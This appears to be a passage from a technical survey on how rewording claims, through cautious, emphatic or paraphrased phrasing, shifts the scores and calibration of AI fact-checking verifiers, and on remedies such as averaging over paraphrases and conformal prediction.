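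The 100 claims from the worked example had scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20 and an ECE of 0.12. Adding 0.05 to every score raises ECE to 0.14, and subtracting 0.05 lowers it to 0.10. Adding 0.05 only to the claims scored at 0.20, whose scores were too low, lowers ECE from 0.12 to 0.105.

The rewriting study doesn't report ECE for any style, but each style's ECE must be at least the difference between its average score and 0.5, because exactly half of the claim–image pairs are supported.

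| Model | Average score, original | Average score, cautious | Lowest possible ECE, original | Lowest possible ECE, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.054 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.617 | 0.666 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.785 | 0.839 | 0.285 | 0.339 |

Cautious wording raised this lower limit on ECE for 10 of the 11 models, because most of them already accepted too many claims. Qwen3-VL-8B was the exception, but its actual ECE could be well above the limit with either wording. Persuasive wording lowered the limit for some models, including Gemma-4-26B, for which it fell from 0.086 to 0.054.

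These figures assume that the original labels still apply after rewording. If an altered table shows 46.4%, for example, a claim reworded to say "approximately 46.6%" keeps the label "refuted." A verifier that raises its score for that claim may be right, but its measured ECE gets worse.

A developer who calibrates only on plainly worded claims will miss the extra shift on cautious ones. Calibrating each style separately could remove the average shift.

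### Emphatic wording

Emphatic wording can raise or lower a claim's score. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model reword 191,817 claims from FEVER and a related dataset in five emphatic styles. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims without seeing evidence. The table gives the average probability of "supported" that the fine-tuned model assigned to false claims.

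| Wording | Typical feature | Average score on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sensationalist | Exclamations and vivid adjectives | 0.431 |
| Prestige | Praise for the person or thing | 0.495 |
| Original | None | 0.529 |
| Authoritative | "According to a widely recognized authority" | 0.569 |
| Emotional | Words such as "legendary" | 0.592 |
| Consensus | "It is widely acknowledged that" | 0.618 |

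Consensus wording, "It is widely acknowledged that", raised the score by 0.089. A change of meaning can't easily explain this, because the phrase adds a condition and so should make the claim harder to satisfy. The model was a poor verifier, though, with a balanced accuracy of 51 to 57 percent across the six wordings, and the test set had only 999 claims. A verifier given evidence might depend less on tone.

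Wording also affects people's judgments. In 2,400 judgments made without looking anything up, participants accepted false claims at different rates depending on the wording, while their acceptance rate for true claims showed no reliable difference. A verifier trained on such judgments could learn these effects.

### Stable rankings, unstable scores

Older work found that rewording claims hardly affects how well scores rank them. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) tested eight open models on simple facts, such as where Victor Hugo was born, and false versions of them. One of the models, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, and the researchers kept those that an entailment model judged equivalent, an average of about eight per statement. They measured ranking with the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, is higher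 when true statements get higher scores than false ones. This area varied by only 5 to 10 percentage points between sets of paraphrases.

Scores for single facts were much less stable. The best method was a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For many facts, its score hardly changed between paraphrases, but for some the standard deviation reached 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means about half the paraphrases scored near 0 and half near 1.

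Rewording can change the scores of individual claims while leaving a verifier's ranking quality and ECE about the same. This happens if each wording causes errors on a different tenth of the claims, so that a particular claim's score depends on which wording it happens to get. A style that shifts all scores equally also leaves the ranking unchanged if every claim is written in that style. Mixing styles can harm the ranking, because a false claim in cautious wording can score higher than a true one in plain wording.

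The wording of the verifier's instructions can matter as well as the wording of the claim. Dixon (2026) reworded the prompts for 24 simulated scenarios with known correct probabilities in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*. With two OpenAI models, the calibrated probabilities stayed within a preset margin in 93.8 and 100 percent of cases. The rates fell to 70.8 and 81.3 percent when the prompt kept the same information but put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers.

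A constant score would pass any test of stability, so Dixon also checked that the probabilities responded to real changes. Contradictory evidence moved them in the right direction in 95.8 and 100 percent of repeats. Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rewording the request for a confidence rating changed the ratings more than rewording the request for an answer did.

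### Averaging over paraphrases

A verifier can score several paraphrases of a claim and average the results, so that no single wording decides. Let s_j be the score of paraphrase j, s̄ the average of all m scores, and y the outcome. Then

$$(\bar s-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_j(s_j-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_j(s_j-\bar s)^2$$

When a claim's paraphrases get different scores, the squared error of the average score is lower than the average squared error of the individual scores by exactly the variance of the scores. For example, if three paraphrases of a true claim score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their squared errors average 0.117, but the squared error of their average score is 0.09.

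Averaging a verifier's scores across paraphrases of a claim can raise ECE even when it lowers the Brier score. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each of two paraphrases gets a calibrated score of 0.8 or 0.2, with independent errors. When both score 0.8, the claim is true 94 percent of the time, but the average is still 0.8. Averaging lowers the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13 and raises ECE from 0 to 0.10. In practice, one model's errors on two paraphrases overlap, so the effect is smaller. Still, a developer should average the scores before fitting any temperature.

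Averaging scores over paraphrases pulls them toward the middle, which helps the many language models that start out overconfident. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling over paraphrases of a prompt improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) paraphrased each candidate answer by translating it into another language and back, then added up the paraphrases' probabilities. Adding makes sense there because the model splits an answer's probability among its different wordings. A verifier scores each wording of a claim separately, so it should average.

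Averaging over paraphrases removes random variation but not a bias that they all share, and paraphrases by language models do share one. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase scientific findings and radiology reports. Between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrased findings expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the study's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Another language model made these comparisons, and it agreed with the consensus of human annotators better than a typical annotator did, although people often disagree about certainty.

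If paraphrases turn "may cause" into "causes," the average score partly reflects a stronger claim than the author made. In Belem and colleagues' tests, instructions to the model reduced this distortion but didn't eliminate it.

### Penalizing disagreement in training

A developer could instead train the verifier to give all paraphrases of a claim similar scores by adding a penalty for their variance:

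$$\mathcal L=\frac1m\sum_j(s_j-y)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j(s_j-\bar s)^2$$

Suppose a verifier scores several paraphrases of a claim, and its training loss is the average Brier score plus λ times the variance of those scores. If s̄ is the mean score and y is the claim's label, the loss equals (s̄ − y)² + (1 + λ) × variance. Training on paraphrases with the Brier score therefore penalizes disagreement between the scores even when λ is zero. A larger λ increases the penalty, but a verifier can also reduce it to zero by giving every claim the same score. The penalty is a mistake if the paraphrases differ in meaning, since "46.6%" and "approximately 46.6%" should sometimes get different scores.

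No published factuality verifier appears to use an explicit penalty of this kind. The nearest method, from *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations, using each question and up to six paraphrases with the same label. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, adding the paraphrases raised accuracy on reworded questions from 79.8 to 80.4 percent. The average change in the correct answer's score after rewording fell only from 0.060 to 0.057.

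The training loss is cross-entropy plus soft-binned ECE. Xin and colleagues also applied the method to FEVER, and this appears to be the only case of training a fact-checking model on a version of ECE.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns scores into sets of labels. For a true-or-false claim, the set can be "true," "false" or both. Xin and colleagues give each label a misfit value of 1 minus its probability, averaged over the paraphrases. Using a set of labeled claims, they set a threshold so that about 90 percent of the correct labels have misfit values below it. For a new claim, the set contains every label whose misfit value is at or below the threshold.

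The method guarantees that at least 90 percent of such sets will contain the correct label if the new claims come from the same distribution as the labeled ones. This rate, called coverage, is an average over all claims. The guarantee doesn't mean that 70 percent of the claims scored at 0.7 are true.

For example, suppose a verifier scores every claim either 0.95 or 0.05, and the label it favors is correct 92 percent of the time at each score. Each prediction set contains only the favored label, coverage is 92 percent, and ECE is 0.03. Replacing the scores with 0.99 and 0.01 changes the threshold but not the sets, so coverage stays at 92 percent while ECE rises to 0.07.

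Rewording can break the guarantee if the new claims have been through a rewriter and the labeled ones haven't. Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original. Belem and colleagues' results make that condition doubtful for some texts. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20 percent of medical examples after one round of paraphrasing and 40 percent after five. Xin and colleagues don't claim that their own paraphrases meet the condition, and in one test on exam questions, coverage fell to 85.5 percent.

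Averaging didn't always make the sets more stable. On the multiple-choice questions, each with six options, averaging the language model's raw probabilities over six versions raised the number of labels that entered or left a set after rewording from 0.36 to 0.58 per question. With the trained classifier, averaging lowered it from 0.20 to 0.17. With six paraphrases, the full method also took 23 to 83 times as long as a single pass through the language model, mostly because of the time needed to write the paraphrases.

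The FEVER test used Qwen3-8B and a coverage target of 90 percent. The table gives coverage in percent.

| Source of the scores | Original wording | Only the test claims reworded | All claims reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities, one wording | 93.7 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Raw probabilities, averaged over paraphrases | 93.7 | 90.7 | 89.4 |
| Trained classifier, averaged over paraphrases | 94.0 | 91.2 | 90.5 |

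The trained classifier had the highest coverage in each column, but it beat the single-wording scores by less than a percentage point. The average set size was 1.000 throughout, and almost every set contained exactly one label, so coverage here is practically the same as accuracy, and the sets didn't mark any claims as uncertain. Xin and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They report coverage and set size for FEVER but not ECE, so it is unknown whether the classifier's probabilities stayed calibrated on the reworded claims.
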